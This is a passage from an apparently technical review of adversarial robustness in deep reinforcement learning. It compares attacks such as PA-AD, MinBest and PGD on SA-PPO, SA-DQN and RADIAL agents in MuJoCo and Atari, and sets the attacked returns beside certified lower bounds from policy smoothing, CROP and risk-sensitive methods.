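The penalty is a likely cause. SA-PPO training makes the policy less sensitive to perturbations, so the random perturbations of an untrained SA-RL adversary change the torques even less and give it less to learn from. PA-AD's actor instead uses the gradient to find the perturbation that changes the torques most, and gradients tend to be a better guide in a smoother network. If this is right, the penalty protected the agent partly by making a good attack harder to learn. A high return under SA-RL would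 then be weaker evidence of robustness for an SA-PPO agent than for an ordinary one.

### Why limiting the action did not protect the return

SA-PPO's penalty comes from the 2020 theorem that limits the lost return to a constant times the largest total variation distance between the agent's normal and perturbed action distributions. At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is close to 20,000 times the largest reward, so this limit is lower than the largest possible loss only when the distance is below about 0.01. That discount factor is still common, and *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, uses it with the same budgets for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

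A short argument shows where such a large constant comes from. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance and $R$ the largest absolute reward. Run the agent with and without the attack from the same start, and match the random draws so that the two runs agree as often as possible. While both are in the same state, their actions differ with probability at most $\delta$ per step. The chance that they have differed at least once by step $t$, counting from zero, is therefore at most $(t+1)\delta$. After that the argument assumes the worst, a loss of $2R$ at every step. The total is

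$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(t+1)\,\delta\,2R=\frac{2R\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is the corrected constant from Andam and colleagues. The effective episode length, $1/(1-\gamma)=100$ steps, appears in it twice because an action can differ at any of about 100 steps and can spoil about 100 later ones. In the argument, a torque that is off by a thousandth also counts as a completely different action.

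A distance of 0.01 corresponds to a tiny change in torque. If a PPO agent draws one torque from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting the mean by $d$ changes the distribution by about $0.4\,d/\sigma$. To stay below 0.01, no perturbation may move the mean by more than 2.5% of a standard deviation. The 2020 paper also tests SA-DDPG, a related method for policies that choose actions deterministically. SA-DDPG's proven limits on action change were a few times smaller than those of the baselines, which gives a rough idea of the penalty's effect.

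For the agents in the table, the theorem guarantees even less. In *ATLA robust RL*, the repository with their code and trained agents, Zhang, Chen and colleagues instruct testers to switch off random sampling of actions, so that the agent always outputs the mean torque. Two deterministic policies have a total variation distance of 1 whenever their torques differ, so the theorem allows any loss. The 2020 paper acknowledges this problem for SA-DDPG and avoids it by adding Gaussian noise to the actions in its analysis.

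This bound is too loose to show that the return must fall. To see how it can, suppose a robot's policy corrects a tenth of any sideways lean at each step, while wrong torques can add at most 0.01 of lean per step. Full-size errors in random directions mostly cancel and produce a typical lean of about 0.023, while full-size errors in one direction build up towards 0.1. A robot that topples at 0.08 would usually survive the random errors but fall within 16 steps under the steady ones. MAD looks for large errors regardless of their direction, whereas a trained adversary can learn to keep pushing the same way.

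The certificate for each step does not prevent this build-up, because it only compares the agent's torque with the torque the agent would have chosen from the true reading in the same state, and that state may already be bad. The penalty may also be less effective in such states. The theorem takes a maximum over all states, but SA-PPO training replaces the maximum with a sum over states that the agent visits without an attack, and most of those are far from the state of an Ant robot running backwards.

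Where the physics is simple, limiting the change in action can be enough to protect an agent, at least against one-step attacks. In InvertedPendulum, a cart balances a pole. Under the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues ran in 2020, with a budget of 0.3, an ordinary DDPG agent's reward fell from 1,000 to 92, while the convex SA-DDPG agent kept the full 1,000. They write that it is difficult to bound rewards by bounding actions, and name this environment as an exception.

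### Increasing the penalty

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested whether penalising changes in action more heavily would make Hopper agents more robust. They attacked agents trained with different penalty weights, and none reached the return of 1,772 under attack that their best agent trained against a learned adversary did. With the largest weight, 1.0, the agent earned only 1,436 even without an attack, 61% less than the agent in the table, which they trained with a weight of 0.03.

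The better agent also had memory and trained for 5 million steps instead of 2 million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. PA-AD also later reduced that agent's return to 1,232. But the loss of clean return is still informative. A hopping robot has to respond to small differences in its tilt to keep its balance, and the penalty discourages any response to differences smaller than the budget. The gridworld with traps had the same conflict. HalfCheetah's episodes do not end when it falls over, so its policy may depend less on such fine corrections, which could be why its agent held up.

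Andam and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with newly trained agents and 2,328 adversaries per agent. One group of agents was trained with a fixed weight on the SA-PPO penalty. For the other group, training automatically raised the weight whenever an estimate of the return at risk exceeded a chosen tolerance and lowered it otherwise. For each robot and method, they reported the agent that did best under attack.

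| Robot | Fixed weight, no attack | Fixed weight, strongest attack | Adjusted weight, no attack | Adjusted weight, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |

With a fixed weight, the 2021 result recurred. Hopper lost 68% of its return, Walker2d lost 93%, and HalfCheetah lost 23%. This time RS alone exposed the collapse on Walker2d, reducing its return to 803.

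On Walker2d, the adjusted weight raised the return under the strongest attack almost tenfold and lowered the clean return by only 6%, even though the penalty still measures the same change in action. Much of the collapse on this robot therefore seems to come from how training applied the penalty, and a better schedule can avoid it. Adding the SA-PPO penalty to RADIAL had a similar effect, raising the lowest return on Walker2d from 543 to 3,977. On Hopper, the adjusted weight lowered the clean return by a third and brought no benefit, which agrees with the 2021 experiment.

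### What the collapse refutes

The results show that a good score under MAD does not mean an agent is robust. On Ant, the agent's return is 4,662 under MAD, but an adversary with the same budget can force it down to −1,296. MAD is a weak test of SA-PPO agents, which have already trained against it. An agent may lose little return under MAD because its torques hardly change, or because they change in directions that are harmless during that test.

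The proven limit on the change in action still stands, because a low return does not show that any torque moved further than its certificate allows. SA-PPO also keeps its advantage over ordinary PPO, although the advantage is smaller than the early tests suggested. Under PA-AD, the SA-PPO agent earned 856 on Hopper and 1,042 on Walker2d, while the ordinary agent earned 160 and 804. On Ant both agents ran backwards, but the SA-PPO agent lost half as much. It is not clear that the proof itself produces this advantage. In the 2020 tests, SA-PPO agents trained by noisy gradient search, which gives no certificates, kept more return under the strongest one-step attack than those trained with convex relaxation, on all three robots tested. On Humanoid they kept 6,074, compared with 4,690 for the convex agents. Neither Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper nor Sun and colleagues' paper tests Humanoid against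 a learned adversary.

Inferring robustness from SA-RL and PA-AD alone would be just as unsafe. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes an Ant agent, trained with a different algorithm and its own regularisation, that earned a return of 6,719 without an attack. With the usual budget of 0.15, four learned adversaries reduced its return to between 3,684 and 5,152. RS reduced it to 3,088, and a one-step attack on the agent's critic to 2,757.

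## Atari agents with certified actions under attack

A certificate for an Atari agent can rule out any change in its action, whereas one for an SA-PPO agent only limits how far its torques can move. Step-by-step certificates should therefore be more likely to protect the return in Atari. Sun and colleagues tested this on three kinds of released agents: SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and RADIAL-A3C. A3C trains a network to output action probabilities, and during tests the agent takes the most probable action.

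### Certification rates at 1/255

Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN on four games, with perturbations of up to one brightness level per pixel. The table compares the versions trained by PGD search and by convex relaxation, tested over 50 episodes against a ten-step PGD attack.

| Game | Search version, no attack | Search version, PGD | Convex version, no attack | Convex version, PGD | Convex version, actions certified |
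|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

The search version has a certification rate of zero in all four games. It scored perfectly in Pong under attack but lost between 19% and 40% of its score in the other three games. The convex version had no measurable loss in any game, and 50 steps of PGD did no more damage than 10.

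The RoadRunner rate is less settled than the others. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) gives 81.9% for a convex SA-DQN agent that scores 46,372 without an attack. The agent that Sun and colleagues attacked scored 46,440, so it may resemble this agent more than the one in the table. For BankHeist, the 2025 rate is 99.1%, close to the original figure.

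### Why a discrete choice is hard to change

Suppose a Q-network rates "left" at 5.0 and "right" at 4.2, and perturbing the pixels by one brightness level can change this 0.8 difference by at most 0.6. The agent then goes left under every such attack, and the game continues as it would have without one. A robot whose network responds just as weakly still gets a slightly wrong torque at every step, because torque varies continuously.

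The protection can also end abruptly. If the network is roughly linear over the larger box, a change of three brightness levels can shift the difference by 1.8, more than enough to make the agent go right.

SA-DQN training widens the gap between actions' Q-values because its penalty requires a fixed margin between them. Oikarinen and colleagues, who give this margin as 1, object that it distorts the Q-values wherever the true values are closer together. They found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated its future reward in an episode of Freeway. This distortion may partly explain why the fully certified Freeway agent scores 30, while an ordinary DQN agent scores 34.

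Sun and colleagues found these agents much harder to attack than ordinary ones, so they strengthened their attacks. Every attack, including the actor in PA-AD, used 30 PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget. Steps of this size let a pixel that first moves the wrong way still reach the edge of the box. The smaller steps in Zhang and colleagues' version do not allow this.

### Results inside the training budget

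The table gives average scores over 50 episodes. One column shows a variant of MinBest that carries momentum from one gradient step to the next.

| Agent and game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | MinBest | MinBest with momentum | Q-value attack | MAD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,235 | 1,233 | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,237 |
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 46,440 | 45,032 | 40,422 | 43,856 | 42,790 | 45,946 | 38,652 |
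| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 1/255 | 1,060 | 1,037 | 991 | 988 | 1,021 | 1,042 | 999 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 39,102 | 41,584 | 41,824 | 42,330 | 40,572 | 42,014 | 38,214 |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 1/255 | 847 | 847 | 847 | 848 | 848 | 848 | 848 |
| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner | 1/255 | 30,854 | 30,828 | 31,296 | 31,132 | 30,838 | 32,038 | 30,550 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 3/255 | 1,060 | 1,011 | 801 | 460 | 842 | 1,023 | 397 |
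| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 35,598 | 39,866 | 18,994 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 3/255 | 847 | 848 | 644 | 822 | 842 | 834 | 620 |
| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner | 3/255 | 30,854 | 30,690 | 30,198 | 29,936 | 29,988 | 31,170 | 29,768 |

(Sun and colleagues print 842, with the same standard deviation, for the Q-value attack on both RADIAL agents in BankHeist at 3/255. One of the two may be a copying error.)

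On BankHeist, no attack measurably lowered SA-DQN's score. Scores vary so little between episodes that a loss of even 1% would have been detectable. Between 1% and 2% of this agent's steps have no certificate. The bounds at those steps may be too loose to certify actions that no attack could change, changing the actions may do no harm, or all the attacks may have missed a harmful change. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

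SA-DQN did worse on RoadRunner, where far fewer of its actions have certificates. PA-AD removed 17% of the score, about six times the standard error. MinBest removed 13%, and the difference between the two attacks is within sampling error, so there is little sign that planning ahead mattered here. Zhang and colleagues had run PGD with the same objective as MinBest and found no loss. The larger steps in the later attack or a difference between the agents could explain this.

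The RADIAL agents' scores fell little or not at all under attacks of size 1/255. The clearest loss was 7%, for RADIAL-DQN on BankHeist. On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN had a higher average score under five of the six attacks than without an attack, but the unattacked score has a standard error of almost 2,000 points, so it is an unreliable baseline.

The undefended DQN agent on RoadRunner had fallen to 0 under PA-AD with about an eighth of this budget. The settings differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

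### Three brightness levels

Oikarinen and colleagues trained every RADIAL agent by gradually raising the budget from zero to 1/255, and they also computed their certified measures at 1/255. A budget of 3/255 is therefore larger than any covered by the training or the certificates. Sun and colleagues used it because Oikarinen and colleagues had claimed some robustness at that budget.

Using PGD tests, Oikarinen and colleagues concluded that RADIAL-DQN loses very little performance at 3/255. This was untrue for RoadRunner even in their own results, where PGD cut the agent's score from 41,720 to 12,480. PA-AD later cut it from 39,102 to 1,366. This doesn't contradict any certificate, because none covers a perturbation of that size.

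MinBest removed three quarters of the agent's score without a learned adversary, so the weakness was not hard to find. A tester who ran only the Q-value attack could still have missed it, because the agent scored 39,866 under that attack, about the same as with no attack. Random noise reduced the score to 23,766, and a gradient attack that does less damage than noise of the same size has failed. The ranking of the attacks also varies between games. Adding momentum made MinBest much weaker on RoadRunner and much stronger on BankHeist.

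RADIAL-A3C's loss of about 1,100 points on RoadRunner at 3/255 is within sampling error, but it lost 27% of its score on BankHeist. The guarantee does not apply outside the training radius, though the agent does not necessarily fail there. Without an attack, RADIAL-A3C scores much lower than SA-DQN in both games.

Judging by their scores, the agents that Sun and colleagues attacked were probably trained with the first version of RADIAL, which penalises the largest error any Q-value can have within its proven interval. Agents trained with the later overlap penalty did far better under PGD at 3/255, keeping 39,560 of their 44,495 points on RoadRunner and almost their full score on BankHeist. The drop to 1,366 is therefore weak evidence about the final form of the method.

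A later test suggests that learned adversaries remain a problem at this budget. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), which introduces a competing training method, WocaR, reports these averages at 3/255:

| Agent and game | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −9.7 | −19.0 |
| SA-DQN, Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.7 |
| RADIAL-DQN, Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 13.2 |
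| DQN, BankHeist | 1,308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,024 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 1,178 | 1,176 | 928 | 508 |

PA-AD cut SA-DQN's BankHeist score by 61%, although no attack had hurt the agent in that game at a perturbation size of 1/255. PGD cut the score by only 6%. Against the undefended agents, however, PGD did more damage than PA-AD, so the PA-AD adversaries were not optimal and the robust agents' worst-case returns may be lower than the table shows.

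### How a few uncertified steps can decide a game

Oikarinen and colleagues shortened Pong to a single point and searched every sequence of actions that the proven bounds could not rule out. At a budget of 1.15 brightness levels, RADIAL-A3C won the point in every remaining sequence in 14 of 20 runs and lost it in at least one sequence in the other six. The average certification rate was 87.3% in the 14 runs the agent was sure to win and 93.8% in the six it could lose. Twenty runs are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a higher certification rate does not always mean a safer game.

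A simple measure of a step's importance helps explain this. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* uses the gap between the best and worst action values:

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

In Pong, $w$ is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle. Suppose an episode has 95 certified steps with a weight of 0.1 each and five uncertified steps with a weight of 2 each. The certification rate is 95%, but the certified steps account for only 9.5 of the total weight of 19.5, or 49%. An adversary that has learned which steps matter can concentrate its attack on the five uncertified steps, which account for the other 51%.

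On RoadRunner, by contrast, between a fifth and half of SA-DQN's steps had no certificate, yet the strongest attack reduced its score by only 17%. Many of the uncertified steps were probably either safe anyway or unimportant.

### High certification from simple policies

A policy that takes the same action on every screen has a certification rate of 100%. Some of Oikarinen and colleagues' agents seem to have come close to such a policy. When the researchers required a wider margin between actions, RADIAL-DQN scored exactly 896 on BankHeist without an attack and under PGD at 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255. On RoadRunner, the same setting gave 4,870 in all four conditions, compared with 44,495 without an attack under the default margin. The researchers suspect that the policy had collapsed into a simple one.

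On Freeway, an agent trained with the first RADIAL loss had every action certified and scored 21.75 at every attack budget, about 12 points less than an ordinary DQN agent. Agents score in Freeway by crossing a road, and moving up is usually the right action, so a policy can do fairly well while almost ignoring the traffic. A certification rate is therefore of little use without the agent's unattacked score.

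### Single frames and fewer actions

These agents played an easier version of Atari. SA-DQN and RADIAL read one image instead of the usual four, which reduces the input from 28,224 numbers to 7,056. If the network were linear with equal weights, the same budget per pixel would have a quarter of the effect. SA-DQN also chooses from six actions instead of 18, or four instead of six on Pong. With six actions, certifying a step means ruling out five other actions instead of 17.

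Sun and colleagues point out that both changes can make robust training easier. Later work has often kept the single frame. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), for example, trains and tests without frame stacking, and measures robustness by scores under PGD and MinBest attacks and by the certification rate. It also notes that WocaR's official code prepares the game images differently from SA-DQN and RADIAL, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

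Sun and colleagues tested one SA-trained agent on BankHeist in the standard settings, with four frames and all the actions. It was trained with A2C and the same kind of penalty as SA-DQN. PA-AD reduced its score from 1,029 to 836 at 1/255, a loss of 19%, and to 644 at 3/255. MinBest reduced it to 902 at 1/255. The penalty still helped a good deal, since PA-AD at 1/255 reduced an ordinary A2C agent's score from 1,228 to 436. But SA-DQN had lost nothing in the same game with a single frame. The training algorithm also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra frames and actions.

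## Lower bounds on return set beside attack results

PA-AD left an SA-DQN agent with 38,652 points on RoadRunner, but that score cannot show how much less a better adversary would leave. Only a proof can limit the worst-case return from below. A proof and an attack on the same agent bracket the worst-case return between them, and the width of the bracket is the sum of two errors:

$$\text{attacked}-\text{proven}=(\text{attacked}-\text{worst case})+(\text{worst case}-\text{proven})$$

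The worst-case return lies between the proven lower bound and the return measured under attack. A tester sees only the total gap between those two values, which can be wide because the attack is weak, the proof is loose or both. To find out which, the tester has to improve the attack or the proof. If a new adversary lowers the attacked return by 200 points, the old attack missed the worst case by at least 200 points.

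A lower bound on return can be compared with an attack result only if both use the same agent, including any noise it adds to its own observations, and the same budget, norm, starting states, episode length and discounting. Published bounds and attack results rarely match on all of these.

### Greedy and exhaustive worst-case reward

Oikarinen and colleagues describe two ways to turn bounds on single steps into a figure for a whole episode of a game with discrete actions. Both start by listing the actions the agent might take under attack. An action is on the list if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound. Suppose the proven intervals are 4.4 to 5.6 for "left", 3.9 to 4.9 for "up" and 2.0 to 3.0 for "right". The highest lower bound is 4.4, so "left" and "up" are possible and "right" is not.

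An exhaustive search finds the absolute worst-case reward by playing out every sequence of listed actions and keeping the lowest total. If the agent and the game are deterministic, any attacked episode follows one of these sequences, so the lowest total is a true lower bound for that starting state. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of uncertified steps.

The greedy worst-case reward is the total reward from a single sequence of actions. Each step uses the listed action with the lowest Q-value or, for an A3C agent, the lowest probability. The computation grows only linearly with the length of the episode.

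The greedy figure can err in both directions, as a deterministic version of the earlier two-state example shows. In $s_1$, action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ and $a_2$ ends the episode with a reward of 2. In $s_2$, $a_1$ earns 10 and $a_2$ earns −10. The agent prefers $a_1$ in both states, and the proven intervals rule out neither action in either state. The Q-values in $s_1$ are 10 and 2, so the greedy procedure picks $a_2$ and reports 2. The exhaustive search reports −10. The true worst case depends on what the perturbations can really do:

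| Where a perturbation can really cause $a_2$ | Worst-case return | Greedy figure | Exhaustive figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both states | −10 | 2 | −10 |
| Only in $s_1$ | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| In neither state | 10 | 2 | −10 |

The greedy figure is too high in the top row because the greedy method leaves out later attacks, as the one-step attacks do. The exhaustive figure is never too high. In the bottom row, the greedy figure is too low because loose intervals admit an action that no perturbation can cause.

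The exhaustive search covers the greedy sequence, so the exhaustive bound cannot be higher than the greedy figure. If the greedy figure is low, the bound must be at least as low, but if the greedy figure is high, the bound could still be high or low.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two measures on the first 80 steps of Freeway, counting only whether the agent scored its first point. With budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 brightness levels, the measures agreed in every episode. With 1.3 and 1.4, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy figure was too high in the other three. The agreement is encouraging, but the delayed traps that the greedy procedure misses have little chance to appear in 80 steps with a single yes-or-no outcome.

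### Greedy figures beside attack scores

The table gives averages over 20 runs with a budget of 1/255. The attack is ten-step PGD, which doesn't plan ahead, so the policy's scores under it may lie well above the worst case.

| Agent and game | Score under PGD | Greedy worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A3C, Pong | 21 | −21 |
| RADIAL-A3C, Pong | 21 | 21 |
| Ordinary A3C, BankHeist | 1,102.5 | 0.5 |
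| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 975 | 851.5 |
| SA-DQN, BankHeist | 1,237 | 1,196.5 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 |
| SA-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,300 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 44,445 | 45,770 |

On Pong, the ordinary and robust A3C agents scored about the same under PGD, but their greedy figures are as far apart as the game allows. Part of this discrepancy is probably due to PGD being a weak attack. Sun and colleagues' PA-AD reduced an ordinary agent trained with A2C, a method closely related to A3C, to −13 with about an eighth of this budget. Ordinary networks also have very loose bounds, so the ordinary agent's greedy figure of −21 may be far too pessimistic.

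For SA-DQN on RoadRunner, PA-AD gives a tighter upper limit on the worst-case score than PGD does. Under PA-AD, an agent with nearly the same unattacked score earned 38,652 points. The greedy figure is 0, the lowest score the game allows, so the exhaustive bound must also be 0. The bounds certify only 60% of the SA-DQN agent's actions and guarantee no return above 0. Its worst-case score could be anywhere between 0 and about 38,700.

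On BankHeist, the same comparison gives a much narrower range. SA-DQN's lowest score under any of Sun and colleagues' attacks was 1,233, and the greedy figure is 1,196.5. If the exhaustive bound is close to the greedy figure, a better adversary could lower the score only slightly further.

In the RADIAL-DQN row for RoadRunner, the lower bound is 1,325 points higher than the return under attack, so the two numbers do not form a valid bracket. The difference is within sampling error, but the greedy procedure does not rule out such a result in a larger sample.

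RADIAL-A3C's greedy figure on Pong is perfect, although the bounds certify only 75.5% of its actions. Wu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They measured the largest perturbation that provably leaves a Pong agent's action unchanged. This limit was highest as the ball flew towards the agent's paddle, and low just after the serve, when the agent's move hardly matters. If RADIAL-A3C behaves similarly, its uncertified steps are mostly ones where a wrong move doesn't reduce the return.

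### Certifying the total with noise

The exhaustive search becomes impractical after a few dozen uncertified steps. Policy smoothing, the method of Kumar and colleagues, avoids this search by certifying the total reward directly, even if individual actions change. At every step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in its observation, then acts on the noisy observation.

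The budget $B$ limits the combined Euclidean length of all perturbations over the episode. The adversary can choose each one after seeing everything that has happened so far. If the noisy agent reaches some total reward with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it still reaches that total with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose an agent wins 95% of its games with $\sigma=0.2$. A budget of 0.2 cannot push this below 74%, and a budget of 0.4 cannot push it below 36%. The formula contains nothing about the network or the game, so it also applies to continuous actions.

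The same formula was already known for image classifiers, but the proof for classifiers does not apply to games. An attacker of a classifier fixes the perturbation before the defender draws the noise, so the noisy input follows a normal distribution with a shifted centre. In a game, the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has just drawn, and the adversary can use that to choose the next perturbation, so the distribution over a whole episode is no longer a shifted normal one. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting in this way does not help the adversary in the worst possible game. In that game, an adversary that uses its whole budget on a single number in the first observation does at least as well as one that adapts, and the classifier's formula holds for that adversary.

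They also constructed a one-step game in which the bound is exact. The agent takes the good action only if the first number in its noisy observation is below a threshold, and the adversary pushes that number up by $B$. So nobody can improve the formula without assuming something about the game or the policy, though the bound may still be very loose for a particular game.

To bound the average return, the tester plays 10,000 episodes with noise and estimates the probability of exceeding each possible return. The tester then lowers each estimate to allow for sampling error and for the attack, and adds up the results. The bound holds with 95% confidence.

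The method fails on full-length Pong, where the game runs until one side has 21 points. The formula assumes the worst possible game, in which a single perturbation ruins all later rewards, but in Pong a lost point has little effect on the next one. The budget an adversary needs grows with the square root of the number of points, while the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same.

### The attack on smoothed agents

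Kumar and colleagues wrote an attack for the episode-wide budget. At each step it considers only actions whose Q-value is below the best one by more than a threshold. For each of these, it runs PGD only until the agent's choice changes, to save budget. Among the actions it can make the agent take, it picks the one with the lowest Q-value. If no action qualifies, it keeps all its remaining budget for later steps. An adversary with a budget of 1 that uses a perturbation of length 0.6 has $\sqrt{1-0.36}=0.8$ left.

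On the single-point version of Pong and on Cartpole, this attack reduced the return of ordinary agents below the lower bound certified for smoothed agents. Smoothing therefore gives protection on these two tasks that the ordinary agents provably lack.

An adapted version of the attack did far less damage to the smoothed agents than the certificate allows. Kumar and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the certificate is loose or the attack weak, and both are plausible. The certificate's formula assumes the worst possible game, which Cartpole surely is not. The attack averages Q-values over 128 noise samples to find a perturbation that works on average, but the agent acts on a single draw, where that perturbation may fail. The attack also uses a threshold to save its budget for important steps, but its Q-values still assume that no further attack will follow. Because it is a one-step attack,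 the upper bound it gives on the worst-case return may be too high.

### Converting between budgets

Most published attack results use a box with a budget of $\epsilon$. With $d$ numbers per observation and $T$ steps, such an attack can have a combined length of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{dT}$, and a smoothing certificate covers it only if $B$ is at least that large. The last column below gives the noise, $\epsilon\sqrt{dT}/2.33$, that an agent would need for an outcome with a 99% chance to keep at least a 50% chance under attack.

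| Task | New numbers per step | Steps | Box budget | Combined length | Noise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 200 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Pong, one point | 7,056 | about 100 | 1/255 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 6.5 | 2.8 |

Smoothing with this much noise is feasible on Cartpole, where Kumar and colleagues trained agents with noise of up to 0.8. On Pong, the noise would be larger than the difference between a black pixel and a white one. On Walker2d, it would be almost three times the normal variation of each reading, and the robot could hardly balance. Smoothing therefore gives no useful lower bound on return for Atari or MuJoCo agents at the budgets in the attack tables.

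A certificate for combined length $B$ covers every box attack that fits within that length. The reverse conversion fails because a box certificate does not cover an adversary that concentrates the same combined length on one decisive step.

### CROP's reward certificates

CROP, the framework of Wu and colleagues, uses a different budget, limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation at each step to $\varepsilon$. The perturbations over $H$ steps, taken as one vector, therefore have length at most $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. CROP has two ways to bound the return of Q-learning agents.

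One of them, global smoothing, treats the whole episode as a single input, much as policy smoothing does. It gives a bound on the average return and a bound on percentiles. The bound on the average subtracts

$$\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\,(J_{\max}-J_{\min})$$

from the unattacked average, where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. When $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ equals $\sigma$, this removes 80% of the whole range, and Wu and colleagues themselves consider the bound too loose to be useful. The percentile bound is much better. In the same case, it guarantees that the median return under attack is no lower than the 16th percentile without one.

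Wu and colleagues warn that their global bounds do not hold against an adaptive attacker, because the proof requires a perturbation sequence fixed in advance. Almost every attack worth running reacts to the current state, but policy smoothing covers these attacks too. An adversary limited to perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ at each step also stays within a total budget of $B=\varepsilon\sqrt H$, and substituting that $B$ into Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same percentile bound with adaptive attackers included.

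CROP's other method is a tree search similar to RADIAL's exhaustive search. The agent averages its Q-values over 10,000 noisy copies of each observation and takes the action with the highest average. Averaging limits how fast the values can change as the observation changes, so the tester can compute the smallest perturbation that might make the agent switch to each other action. The search explores all action sequences possible with a given $\varepsilon$ and records the lowest return. It then raises $\varepsilon$ to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and continues. This produces a lower bound on return for each range of $\varepsilon$.

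These bounds apply to one starting state in a deterministic game. The searches covered 200 steps on Atari and took from a few hours to five days. The bounds' statistical confidence is lower than it appears. Each averaged value carries a 5% risk of error, so the guaranteed confidence for a search through $N$ attackable states is $0.95^N$, which drops below 50% at 14 states and to 0.6% at 100. Wu and colleagues argue that $N$ is usually small because real attackers can perturb only a few steps, but the adversary in their own definition perturbs every step. Cutting the risk per state to 0.05% would restore 95% confidence for 100 states and widen the error margins by only about 60%.

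On Freeway, the search guaranteed a RADIAL agent a return of at least 2 over 200 steps with $\varepsilon=1.2$ and $\sigma=0.75$. With $\sigma=1.0$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the guarantee fell to 1. If the perturbation applies to the 84-by-84 grey image that these agents take as input, changing every pixel by one brightness level has an $\ell_2$ norm of 84/255, or about 0.33. In that case, the guarantee covers any change of up to three levels per pixel, which is the budget at which RADIAL-DQN collapsed on RoadRunner.

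Ten-step PGD was the only attack run on these smoothed agents. The return under attack never fell below a certified bound, and over a wide range of budgets it exactly equalled the bound from the tree search. At budgets where the two are equal, no adversary could lower the return further from that starting state, so it doesn't matter that PGD optimizes each time step separately. Where the return is above the bound, PGD may have missed the worst case, and a learned adversary might lower the return further.

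A lower bound that matches the attack result does not show that the agent plays well. On Freeway, noise with $\sigma=4$, four times the full range of a pixel, did not reduce the unattacked return of the RADIAL and SA-DQN agents. Averaging over 10,000 noisy copies recovers some of the picture, but an agent that tolerates this much noise probably moves up most of the time whatever it sees. On Pong, where the agent has to follow the ball, the tree search proved a non-zero return only for small noise and small budgets.

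### Risk-sensitive lower bounds

An agent with a good average may still fail badly in some episodes. Li and colleagues, in their paper on risk-sensitive certification, therefore bound a measure that penalises variation in the return $R$:

$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta R}\big],\qquad \beta<0$$

For small $\beta$, this measure is roughly the average return plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. Suppose one agent earns either 100 or 0 with equal probability, and another always earns 45. Their averages are 50 and 45, but with $\beta=-0.01$ the measure gives 38 and 45, so the steadier agent scores higher.

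The adversary has a budget for the whole episode, measured in any $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p$. This excludes the usual box, so the conversion above applies here too. The method builds on ReCePS, a 2024 framework by Mu and colleagues for bounding the average return. The agent again adds Gaussian noise, and a perturbation shifts the distribution of the noisy observations. The proof replaces the set of possible shifted distributions with a larger, simpler set that contains every distribution within a certain statistical distance of the original. Finding the lowest $U_\beta$ over this larger set is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. The bound is looser, however, because the set includes distributions that no adversary can produce.

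For negative $\beta$, $U_\beta$ never exceeds the average return, so a lower bound on $U_\beta$ is also a lower bound on the average. A tester should compute the upper side of the bracket as $U_\beta$ over the attacked episodes. The average return under attack is also a valid upper side, but it makes the bracket wider than necessary.

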